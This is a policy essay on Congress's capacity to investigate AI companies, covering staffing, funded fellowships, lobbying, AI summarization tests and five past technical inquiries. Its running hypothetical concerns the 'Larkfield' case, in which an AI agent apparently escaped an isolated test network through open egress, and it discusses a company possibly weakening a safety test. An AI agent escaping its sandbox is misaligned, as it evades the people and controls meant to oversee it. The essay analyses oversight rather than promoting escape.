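In total, probably several dozen technically trained people are on loan to Congress at any time, besides GAO's own specialists. The Larkfield inquiry would need two or three. So a shortage of technical staff can't be the whole explanation when a committee gets a technical matter wrong or never looks into it. The House antitrust subcommittee had a technologist on a fellowship in 2019 and still didn't run the test of Amazon's search results that reporters later ran. Someone senior has to realize that a test is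 possible, and then give a fellow three months to do it instead of asking for more talking points.

### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows across Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Current and former Horizon fellows were working in federal departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which were both considering AI rules. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

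Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from harms such as discrimination to remote dangers, and that the rules they favored, such as licensing, would protect the biggest companies from competition. Horizon replied that its purpose was to bring expertise into government, not to pursue particular policies. Fellows also work for the office that takes them, and members of Congress can ignore their aides' advice.

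That December, Politico reported that AAAS, through another program, had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. AAAS said the companies had no influence over the fellows, but a committee investigating one of those companies could hardly rely on a fellow whose stipend the company had helped to pay.

TechCongress tries to avoid both problems. It says that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and that no funder supplies more than a fifth of its budget (TechCongress). Outsiders can check these claims against a list of donors.

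A funder's outlook could easily affect which bills a fellow thinks are urgent. It has less room to affect whether a fellow reports an outside connection in a log, since a second engineer can check the same line. When the evidence is ambiguous, though, fear of powerful AI or hope of a job at Larkfield next year could sway a fellow much as politics sways a member. A committee could reduce this danger by publishing who pays each expert and by having two experts with different backers write up the evidence separately. An expert's next employer deserves as much attention as the current funder, but no program can control where its fellows work next.

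Kosar, the former CRS analyst, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself."

Hiring them as permanent staff would remove one kind of dependence but make them dependent on Congress itself. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has sometimes given way when members disliked its work. First Branch Forecast recounts that in 2006 an analyst accurately described to a journalist his own report on the limits of whistleblower protection. This angered a committee chair, and the analyst ended up in another part of the Library of Congress. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on taxes after some members objected to its conclusions, and later reissued it with softer language. For a time, managers told analysts not to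 end a report with a section called "conclusion."

CRS has had new leadership since 2023 and may have changed. Still, given that history, a CRS analyst might hesitate to write that Larkfield's network was open if the company were the largest employer in a committee chair's district. A fellow with a fixed term and a job waiting elsewhere might not hesitate. An inquiry would benefit from having both.

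### How companies teach Congress

When a congressional office has no expert of its own, AI companies readily provide one. Transformer found in the companies' disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget in today's money. Google and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

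Much of lobbying is teaching. When a company sends an engineer to explain how it tests a model, congressional staff learn something true, but they also learn to see the subject as the company does. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts whose views on rules for selling chips he calls "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy." A good staffer can allow for this in a debate over export policy, where opponents also ask for meetings. In an investigation, staff may have nobody else to consult. Larkfield's engineers, for example, may be the only people who can explain what a column in the company's logs means.

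The most ambitious attempt to teach senators about AI was the series of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organized in the fall of 2023. The first brought Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other executives to the Capitol, along with union and civil rights leaders. The sessions were closed to the public and the press.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. They object that executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims, and they note that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, held public hearings. Both work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and have testified to Congress. In June 2023 they and Encode Justice, a youth group, wrote to ask Schumer to publish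 the briefing materials and open later meetings. The Senate has never released a full record of the discussions.

Schumer wanted a franker conversation than a hearing allows, and closed forums can help with that. A senator may not want to ask on television what a model's weights are, and a company may describe a weakness in private that it would never mention in public. The first forum lost some of this advantage because senators had to submit their questions in writing. Schumer's office published written statements from many of the participants, but prepared statements are less frank than the conversation he wanted.

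Congressional investigators also question people in private, but a deposition produces a transcript that staff can compare with the company's logs. The forums left no comparable record. If an executive told sixty senators in September 2023 that his company always sealed its test networks, nobody can now quote him. The lack of a record hurt fact-finding more than the privacy did, and a future leader could fix that by keeping a transcript and releasing it later.

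Hickok and Rotenberg also think the secrecy helped kill AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. That seems doubtful, because Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Congress has since held dozens of public hearings on AI without passing much.

### Can AI tools stand in for staff?

Congress might be able to make up for missing people with software, and its staff are already trying. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that both chambers use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that in June 2026 an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Aides to Representative Keith Self built a tool that summarizes bills, suggests floor strategy and drafts a statement of a bill's regulatory impact. It costs less than a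 dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration.

That committee held a hearing on June 25, 2026, with CRS's director, Karen Donfried, as the witness. Legis1, a congressional news and data service, reported a widely repeated figure from the hearing, that less than 3 percent of AI-written bill summaries had met CRS's "accuracy standards." The figure is real, but Legis1's description of it is too narrow.

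The Congressional Research Service (CRS) used six products based on large language models to generate 3,000 summaries of about 1,000 bills. Its staff then judged whether each summary was fit to publish. A summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective, so one with every fact right could still fail. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that about 3 percent, or some 90 summaries, met that standard. The task is difficult partly because a CRS summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law.

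Donfried did not name the six products, which were free versions of popular ones. Her written testimony dates the tests to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) supports that date, since CRS was already working with five models in March 2024. The result is good evidence that a free chatbot of 2024 could not do this job unaided. AI has improved so much since then that the result is almost no evidence about the models of December 2026.

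Even for 2024, the figure is hard to interpret because CRS did not break it down by product. Six products each summarizing 1,000 bills would have produced 6,000 summaries, so evidently not every product summarized every bill. If each wrote 500 summaries, one product could have passed 18 percent of the time while the other five never passed. CRS also did not say how often a human analyst's first draft would pass the same review without changes.

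Members at the hearing mostly treated the number as a measure of AI's reliability. Representative Julie Johnson said it showed that lawmakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Donfried advised members to come to CRS first because she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis," according to the Committee on House Administration.

Her agency, CRS, has since chosen a more modest use for AI. The twelve analysts who write bill summaries can't keep up, so thousands of bills have none. CRS now wants AI to help with parts of that work, such as spotting which bills are about to reach the floor. It already uses AI to write code for graphics and to sort public comments on regulations. In fiscal 2027 it plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot over twelve months, so the new majority may have to wait until the fall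 of 2027 for results.

The standard CRS applies to AI output will matter as much as the models it uses. Wilson (2026), testifying to the House subcommittee that funds Congress, recalled the acting Librarian of Congress saying that CRS could not accept a single hallucination, meaning something a model makes up and states confidently. That rule is sensible for text CRS will publish under its own name, but it would be a poor one for a first pass through evidence.

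Reading Larkfield's records is in some ways an easier job for AI than summarizing a bill. A current model could go through a night's commands in minutes, list every attempt to reach an outside address, and find the staff message about open "egress." If the model invents a connection, an engineer can check the records and see that it isn't there. A missed connection is harder to catch, though running a second model over the same files would help. One engineer with such a tool might do work that would have taken five a few years ago.

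A committee can't paste subpoenaed trade secrets into a free public chatbot. In his budget testimony, *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, the acting Librarian says the Library has so far had to work within public models (Newlen, 2026). He asked for a platform of the Library's own that could handle confidential data, and the Library put the cost at $5.4 million, including the $1.6 million for CRS. The platform's first models would be trained on legislative data and library catalogs, so it would need more work before it could help with network logs.

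A committee that uses AI tools may also depend on the companies it investigates. Three of the five products CRS plans to compare come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's critics would object if a committee used ChatGPT to investigate the company, and OpenAI would object if the committee used Claude, a competitor's model. The committee could instead run a model with public weights on its own machines, but that again requires somebody who knows how. A model also can't read a file that Larkfield never handed over. To notice that the firewall's history begins suspiciously late, the committee would need someone who has seen such a history before, or who at least knows to ask the model what is missing.

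### What would settle it

Nobody now knows whether the House has ten committee staff with technical training or a hundred. As a first step, each committee could report how many of its staff have such training, how long they have worked there, and whether any of them has worked on an investigation that depended on technical records.

A trial would be more informative. GAO could take an old computer break-in whose cause is well established and give the raw records, with the names changed, to four small teams: committee lawyers alone, lawyers with a TechCongress fellow, lawyers with a current AI model, and GAO's own network specialists. Each team would have a month to write findings, and outside engineers would grade them against the known cause. The trial might cost less than one of OTA's old reports.

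If the lawyers and their fellow did about as well as GAO's specialists, Congress could begin an AI inquiry in January with the people it can borrow. If they confidently blamed the wrong server, Congress would have a strong reason to hire permanent engineers first. The performance of the team with the AI model might be the most interesting, particularly if a file were missing.

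## Whether past inquiries that relied on experts got the technical facts right

Past inquiries offer a rough substitute for that trial, which nobody has run, because other people later checked some of their technical findings. The House committee that reinvestigated President Kennedy's assassination got its best-known technical finding wrong. A House subcommittee's case against an immunologist relied on a forensic analysis that did not hold up at a hearing. Congressional staff were much more accurate about JPMorgan's trading losses and the Boeing 737 MAX. The Senate's study of Russian propaganda on social media is harder to judge because the platforms decided what the experts would see.

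### The police recording from Dallas

In 1978, a House select committee investigated whether a Dallas police recording contained the shots that killed President Kennedy. A police microphone had stuck open on November 22, 1963, and headquarters recorded several minutes of engine noise and static on a plastic Dictabelt, with no audible shots. The official inquiry of 1964 had concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald fired every shot from the Texas School Book Depository, so a shot from anywhere else would mean there was a second gunman.

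The House Select Committee on Assassinations chose its experts with some care. It hired Bolt Beranek and Newman, an acoustics firm whose co-founder Richard Bolt had chaired the Watergate tape panel. The firm had helped prosecutors establish which guardsmen fired first at Kent State University in 1970. According to the committee's *JFK Assassination Records*, the firm's chief scientist, James Barger, had the original belt, a tape copy and a tape of the other police radio channel.

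Barger's method used echoes. The sound of a gunshot in a city square reaches a microphone directly and then again off each building, and the gaps between the echoes depend on where the gun and the microphone are. His team found six bursts of noise on the belt that might be shots. In August 1978 the committee had marksmen fire 12 test shots in Dealey Plaza, from the depository window and from the "grassy knoll" ahead of the president's car, while microphones at 36 places along the route recorded the echoes. Comparing each of the 432 resulting patterns with each of the six bursts took 2,592 comparisons. Barger counted an echo as a match if it arrived within six thousandths of a second of one on the belt. Fifteen comparisons scored well enough, and he threw out six that made no sense, including one in which the gunman would have been aiming away from the car. Of the nine left, eight matched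 test shots from the depository and one matched a test shot from the knoll.

Barger estimated that any single match had an even chance of being a coincidence. If a burst had three matches, the chance that all three were coincidences was one in eight, so there was about an 88 percent chance that the burst was a shot. With two matches, the chance was 75 percent. The knoll burst had one match, so in September, four days after finishing the comparisons, Barger told the committee that the chance of a shot from the knoll was 50 percent.

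The committee then asked two more experts to narrow this down. Mark Weiss of Queens College, another member of the Watergate tape panel, and his associate Ernest Aschkenasy had already reviewed Barger's plans after the Acoustical Society of America suggested suitable experts. They identified the buildings that had produced the echoes and calculated when each echo would arrive for many gun and microphone positions, without firing more shots. They also allowed for the roughly five feet that a motorcycle moving at 11 miles an hour would travel while the echoes arrived. They found positions that fitted the knoll burst to within one thousandth of a second. Random noise is much less likely to fit that closely, and they put the chance below 5 percent. The committee reported a 95 percent probability of a shot from the knoll.

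That last step was a mistake in reasoning, whatever the belt recorded. Suppose someone thought beforehand that a knoll shot had one chance in ten. In a hundred such cases, there would be ten real shots, which we can assume would all match, and noise would match in four or five of the other ninety. A match would then mean a real shot about 69 percent of the time. The answer is 95 percent only for someone who starts from even odds. Barger did estimate even odds, but he based that on the same burst, so the committee was partly counting the same evidence twice.

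Weiss and Aschkenasy also had no time to try their stricter test on the three bursts that seemed to come from the depository. Doing so would have been a natural check on the test, because almost everybody agreed that Oswald had fired from there.

Barger checked the new work and approved it, as Weiss and Aschkenasy had approved his. All three assumed that the open microphone was in Dealey Plaza during the shooting. The committee looked for a motorcycle in the right place, and photographs suggested it was Officer H. B. McLain's. But the sirens on the recording start about two minutes after the supposed shots, and McLain said after testifying that he had turned on his siren at once. If so, the microphone couldn't have been his. The committee decided that he was mistaken, partly because the acoustic analysis had put the microphone where he was.

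McLain testified on December 29, 1978. The committee filed its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1978) the same day, a few days before its mandate ran out. After two years and $6 million, it had found a probable conspiracy. According to Time's *An unexpected conclusion*, that finding relied almost entirely on the acoustics. Some members objected. Representative Christopher Dodd explained in *Views and Dissent of Members of the Committee* that he couldn't accept that Oswald had fired all three of the other shots because, if the acoustics were right, two of them had come less than two seconds apart.

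The Justice Department asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to re-examine the recording. The council appointed twelve specialists under the physicist Norman Ramsey, including Richard Garwin, who later advised OTA on missile defense. The decisive clue came from Steve Barber, an Ohio man with no scientific position, who had listened to a copy of the recording that came with a magazine. The council's *Report of the Committee on Ballistic Acoustics* (1982) acknowledges that he wrote to the panel to say he could hear words from the second police channel on the first. The open microphone had evidently been near another police radio.

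On the recording, the county sheriff is saying "hold everything secure" at the point where Weiss and Aschkenasy had identified the knoll shot. He gave that order after the president's car had left for the hospital. The National Research Council panel concluded that the bursts of sound came about a minute after the assassination, according to the Sixth Floor Museum's *Acoustics Panel*. The panel wrote that "reliable acoustic data do not support a conclusion that there was a second gunman." Barger's firm had held a tape of the second channel since May 1978.

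The argument has not fully ended. In 2001 Donald Thomas, a government entomologist, published a paper that defended the knoll shot and raised its probability to more than 96 percent. Members of the panel replied in 2005. In the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Acoustics Overview and History*, a defender of the finding complains that most critics attack the supporting evidence rather than the echo matches. But the panel's case looks much stronger, because the matches mean little if the microphone picked up the sounds a minute too late, and defenders have to explain how the sheriff's words got onto the belt before he spoke them.

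### The immunologist's notebooks

In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a paper with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore on how an inserted gene changes the antibodies that mice make. A junior colleague, Margot O'Toole, found 17 notebook pages that did not seem to fit the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into her complaint, and so did a three-member panel for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found errors but no fraud.

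Representative John Dingell, whose House subcommittee oversaw the NIH, wasn't satisfied. His subcommittee asked the Secret Service, whose laboratory examines forged money and documents, to check whether Imanishi-Kari had produced her data when she said she had. The examiners compared inks, paper, dents from writing on the page above, and the printed tapes from the machines that counted radioactivity in her samples. They concluded that she had probably made some pages after the dates on them, and the subcommittee presented the findings in public hearings. The government reopened its investigation after hearings in 1988 and 1989, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996). In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity found that she had fabricated data and proposed barring her from federal research money for ten years.

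Thereza Imanishi-Kari appealed to the Department of Health and Human Services, where two members of the Departmental Appeals Board and an outside scientist heard the case. The hearing took six weeks and covered more than 70 laboratory notebooks. It was her first chance to cross-examine the witnesses against her. In June 1996, the panel rejected all the charges (*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996)).

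The panel thought the examiners were competent and generally accepted the results of their physical tests. But the examiners had wrongly assumed that Imanishi-Kari's main notebook was a diary of experiments in the order in which she did them. She kept loose pages and tapes in folders and piles around her office, and sorted them months later with approximate dates. She put them into a binder only in 1988, after Congress subpoenaed her data and a lawyer advised her to organize it. It was therefore normal for her to write a page in 1986 about an experiment done in 1984. The examiners seem to have taken their idea of the notebook from an ambiguous letter by another of her lawyers.

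The examiners did look for a standard to compare her notebook with. The subcommittee obtained 26 other MIT notebooks at their request, and the collection eventually grew to about 60. But some were neat bound volumes and others were manila folders of loose tapes and scribbled notes, so there was no normal notebook. The examiners also avoided learning about the science, to stay objective. They found it odd that she had cut so many tapes into strips, but an immunologist could have told them that she needed to line up results from different experiments.

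The examiners' own records had similar faults. Many of the plates from their ink tests had broken or faded by the time of the hearing, and one examiner admitted relying on "cryptic" notes that he didn't expect anyone else to interpret. The panel thought the episode showed how hard it is to read another scientist's old records, and it didn't conclude that his results were wrong.

The panel had to decide whether the government had shown that fraud was more likely than not, so its ruling did not prove that Imanishi-Kari did nothing wrong. The panel called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts," and critics such as Walter Ehrlich, in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter to The Scientist, were unhappy with the outcome. But the Office of Research Integrity had conceded that the disputed data, if real, were enough to support the paper, and its case depended on forensic work that could not support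 the charge.

### JPMorgan's risk model

The inquiry closest to auditing an AI company's own measurements was a Senate investigation of JPMorgan. In 2012 traders in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed its spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The press called one of the traders the London Whale. Early that year the office had replaced its risk model. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Democrat Carl Levin and Republican John McCain, examined whether the new model measured risk better or only made it look smaller.

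The measure was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. JPMorgan calculated what its current positions would have lost on each of the previous 264 trading days and averaged the 33 worst results. The limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its own. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million instead of telling the traders to sell. Meanwhile, the office hurried its new model through the bank's internal review. The bank approved the model on January 30 and applied it retroactively from January 27. These figures come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

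| Date in 2012 | Risk on the old model | Risk on the new model | The office's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | $88 million | Not yet in use | $95 million |
| January 27 | $132 million | $66 million | $105 million, a temporary increase |
| April 6 | $192 million | $68 million | $95 million |

On January 27 the office was 39 percent over its normal limit by the old model and 31 percent under it by the new one, with the same investments. The bank also left the limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to cut it to $70 million. Since the new model gave about half the old figure, the traders could now take on risk that the old model would have put at roughly $190 million. They did take on more, and the face value of the contracts in their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. By April 6 the old model put the risk at twice the limit,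 while the official figure had barely changed.

The staff were a little careless with one of these numbers, and the error understates their case. They wrote that the new figures stayed 30 to 50 percent below the old ones until May, but the April 6 figures in their own footnote are about 65 percent apart.

JPMorgan's defense was partly reasonable. It said that the office had been planning the change for more than a year and that the old model exaggerated the risk. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who designed the new model, pointed out that the bank's losses should have exceeded its value-at-risk figure on about five days in every hundred but hadn't once in the previous year. This suggests that the old figure was too high. The staff reported his argument and accepted that a lower figure could be more accurate.

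The staff then looked at records from the time. In December 2011, Hagan's boss sent a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, the figure that decides how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Changes to three models would account for $7 billion of the cut: $5 billion, $1.5 billion and, from the value-at-risk model, $0.5 billion. Changes to the investments would account for the rest. In March a colleague warned Hagan by telephone not to put his ideas for "optimizing" the bank's capital in email. The staff had a recording of the call because British rules required the bank to tape calls about trading.

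The staff also learned that Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model before and that he typed data into spreadsheets by hand every day. The bank's reviewers had called this process "error prone" but approved it. JPMorgan's own task force later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 divided by 105, or about 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or about 4.8 percent, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. Hagan mouthed the word "wow" when the staff told him that his model had halved the official risk on its first day.

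Most of the staff who did this were lawyers. They worked for nine months with nearly 90,000 documents, more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, and over 25 interviews, and they consulted outside experts on derivatives. The bank gave them daily results from both models, so they didn't need to rebuild either one. Bank regulators had examined the model, and the task force published its own report two months before the staff's report. Several traders in London refused interviews and could not be subpoenaed, but the bank's representatives read out parts of the task force's notes from interviewing them.

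The account has held up. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted breaking securities law. American prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding losses but dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer trusted their main witness. That case was about how the traders valued their positions, so it does not affect the findings on the model.

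An AI company could do something similar with a safety test. If Larkfield changed its hacking test and its agent's score fell by half, a committee should ask how the same agent scored on the old and new tests, who wanted the change, and whether Larkfield also lowered the score at which it would hold back a release. A lawyer could ask those questions, but finding an error like the one in Hagan's spreadsheet requires someone who checks formulas.

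### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee, under Democrat Peter DeFazio, investigated why Boeing had designed the plane as it did and why the FAA had approved it. Over 18 months, the majority staff held five hearings, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of documents, and conducted about two dozen interviews. They published their final report in September 2020.

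Much of it is about MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor on the outside of the plane indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum amount MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail each time it acted, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

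Crash investigators had already explained most of this, so the House staff didn't have to work out from wreckage what the software had done. Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data within days of the first crash and published a preliminary report the next month. Ethiopian investigators did much the same in 2019. That September the NTSB criticized Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and in October a team of international regulators reviewed the FAA's approval of the plane.

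The staff's own contribution was evidence from inside Boeing. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A lawyer could see why the delay mattered once crash investigators had shown what MCAS did. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the staff that he had approved the more powerful MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had taken place.

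Later events mostly support the report. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Ethiopian investigators again blamed the software in their final report, in December 2022. The NTSB disagreed with them about why the sensor had failed and thought they had said too little about the crew, but the House findings on Boeing's design hardly depend on that dispute. A better criticism is that the House report covers Boeing and the FAA much more fully than the airlines, though Indonesian investigators had also found fault with a repair shop and with the airline's maintenance and crew. Republicans didn't sign the House report, but both parties backed a law in December 2020 to tighten the approval of new aircraft.

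### Russian propaganda on social media

The Senate Intelligence Committee gave two outside teams the same data, millions of posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. The committee wanted to know what the company had posted and whom it was trying to reach. New Knowledge, a Texas cybersecurity company, led one team. Researchers at Oxford University and the analysis firm Graphika formed the other. The committee published both teams' reports in December 2018.

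New Knowledge's team studied about 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts, 61,500 Facebook posts and 1,100 YouTube videos. Both teams found that the Russian accounts had heavily targeted Black Americans and had favored Donald Trump. New Knowledge also found that people had liked, shared or commented on the Instagram posts about 187 million times, compared with 77 million times for the Facebook posts. This corrected the public's understanding, because Facebook, which owns Instagram, had said much less about Instagram in its testimony to Congress.

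But the platforms had identified the Russian accounts themselves and decided what to hand over. Neither team could search Facebook's records for accounts that the company had missed, and Google supplied some of its data in a form that software couldn't easily read. The teams worked separately and largely agreed, so they probably read the files correctly, but their agreement doesn't show whether the files covered the whole operation.

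Two days after the reports came out, the New York Times reported that New Knowledge's chief executive, Jonathon Morgan, had taken part in a secret experiment during Alabama's 2017 special Senate election. Its organizers created a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservatives, and tried to make it look as if Russian bots supported the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Morgan, who was not a listed author of his company's report, said the project was small and meant for research. The disclosure still embarrassed the committee, which had asked his company to analyze online deception.

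Nobody has shown that this affected the figures, and the Oxford team had reached similar conclusions without New Knowledge. Special counsel Robert Mueller's investigators, who could use search warrants, described much the same operation. The committee relied on both analyses in a bipartisan report in October 2019. The teams had described what the Russians did, but many people took the huge totals as evidence that the posts had changed votes. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and found no measurable effect on users' opinions or voting.

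### How the five compare

| Inquiry | Data the experts had | Check before publication | Time | Earlier work by others | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy recording | The original belt and tapes of both channels | Two teams, which reviewed each other | About 7 months | Very little on this recording | Main finding overturned |
| Imanishi-Kari | Original notebooks | No cross-examination until 1995 | Several years | Three scientific reviews | Analysis failed to prove fraud |
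| JPMorgan | Results from both models, emails, calls | Staff of both parties worked on it | 9 months | The bank's task force and regulators | Held up |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Company and FAA records | The staff published preliminary findings 6 months earlier | 18 months | Crash investigators and regulators | Mostly held up |
| Russian propaganda | Posts chosen by the platforms | Two teams, working separately | Under 2 years | The platforms, then Mueller's office | Held up on what the Russians posted |

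Five cases can't establish a success rate. These inquiries are famous, and an inquiry may be famous because it went badly wrong. Their findings also didn't receive equal scrutiny afterward. Twelve scientists spent over a year on the Kennedy recording, while nobody seems to have reexamined the Senate staff's work on JPMorgan nearly as thoroughly. The table can only suggest where a committee should be careful.

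The two failures happened even though Barger had the original belt and the Secret Service had the original notebooks. In both cases the experts measured carefully but were wrong about when or how the record was made. An AI inquiry could easily repeat this mistake. If the clocks on two of Larkfield's servers differ by an hour, the agent may seem to have got out before an engineer opened the route it used. A transcript may be a selection that the company's lawyers put together for the committee, much as Imanishi-Kari's binder was. Before anyone analyzes such files, a committee should find out which machine or person produced them, when, and what has happened to them since.

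Independent review helps only if the reviewers are free to question the first experts' assumptions. Weiss and Aschkenasy were well qualified, but the committee asked them to refine Barger's estimate, and they adopted his assumption about the microphone. Barber found the mistake because he could get a copy of the recording and listen to it. A committee can't publish an AI company's security logs, but it could show a draft finding and the evidence behind it to the company's engineers, who would be strongly motivated to find mistakes. Imanishi-Kari could probably have explained her binder to the Secret Service in an afternoon. The company could use the draft to prepare excuses, so the committee should take sworn testimony before sharing it.

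A deadline clearly hurt the Kennedy committee. With another three months, it could have tried the stricter test on the depository shots or had somebody compare the two police channels. A select committee on AI would face the same kind of deadline. However, more time doesn't help if nobody questions the basic assumption. The Secret Service worked on the notebooks for years without doing so.

The staff who investigated JPMorgan and Boeing succeeded partly because other people had already done the hardest technical work. The bank's task force had analyzed the spreadsheet, and crash investigators had explained what MCAS did. The staff could then concentrate on who knew what, and when, as the House antitrust subcommittee did with the technology companies' emails. This supports hiring good counsel, but only when someone else has already established how the system behaved.

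A committee also has to decide whether to believe earlier investigators, who can be wrong too. Dingell's staff had some reason to distrust the scientists who first cleared Imanishi-Kari, because the reviewers at Tufts had been on friendly terms with her. But the scientists turned out to be more reliable than the forensic laboratory.

The inquiries also involved different kinds of work. In the JPMorgan and Boeing inquiries, staff mostly compared a company's public position with numbers and messages in its own files, while Barger and the Secret Service had to infer a hidden event from faint physical traces. An AI inquiry would probably involve both. Finding out whether anyone at Larkfield knew that the download server was open would resemble the work in the Boeing inquiry. If the committee's experts thought that a faint pattern in the logs showed an earlier escape nobody had noticed, they would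 be making the kind of inference Barger made, and the committee should let hostile experts attack that finding before it publishes a probability.

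## Whether Congress can obtain the evidence from AI companies

The staff who investigated JPMorgan had daily results from both of the bank's risk models, and the acoustics experts had the original police recording. An AI company may not provide comparable evidence. One can argue that all three views put too much weight on expertise, and that access to evidence and political will decide an inquiry. A committee can find someone to read a company's logs once it has them, but expertise won't help if the company withholds them.

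Louis Fisher, who spent decades advising Congress on its powers, made a general version of this argument in a 2002 article, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in its oversight manual: "Congress can win most of the time—if it has the will." Fisher was writing about federal agencies, whose budgets Congress sets. Congress has less leverage over private companies, though AI companies want federal contracts and favorable laws.

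A recent case gives the argument some support. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. More engineers on the Democrats' staff would not have given them that power.

### What a committee may demand

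A committee can compel evidence only for a legislative purpose, which means Congress must be able to pass a law on the subject. In *McGrain v. Daugherty*, a Senate committee was investigating why the attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal over government oil leases. It called his brother, a private citizen, who refused to testify. A lower court thought the Senate was putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress can legislate on how the Justice Department works. A committee doesn't need to have a bill in mind, and its inquiry can be legitimate even if it turns up nothing.

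In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court said that Congress may not act as a law enforcement agency or expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. An AI company could object on these grounds if a committee chair had announced that he wanted to see its executives in prison. The objection would probably fail, since courts rarely look into members' motives, but a chair can avoid the argument by naming the law that Congress might write. For Larkfield, that could be a law on how companies isolate their tests.

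In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the court set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. Judges must consider, among other things, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as not affecting other investigations, so Larkfield couldn't rely on it. But it could apply to some AI records. In October 2026 House Democrats demanded that Trump preserve his conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). If a committee subpoenaed those chats from the company, Trump could sue to block the subpoena, as he did when committees subpoenaed his accountants and banks.

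Companies facing lawsuits often want to save their evidence for court. The oil magnate Harry Sinclair gave that reason when he refused to answer the Teapot Dome committee's questions, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for refusing. The Congressional Research Service called the ruling unequivocal in a 2017 report on contempt.

### Who can issue a subpoena

Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, unlike most Senate chairs. In the Senate, the Judiciary, Banking, Commerce and Finance committees generally need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, and the health committee needs a majority vote, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Committees can change these rules in January. Even if they don't, the majority can usually win a vote, so the rules mostly delay a chair and remove the element of surprise. A select committee has subpoena power only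 if the resolution creating it grants that power.

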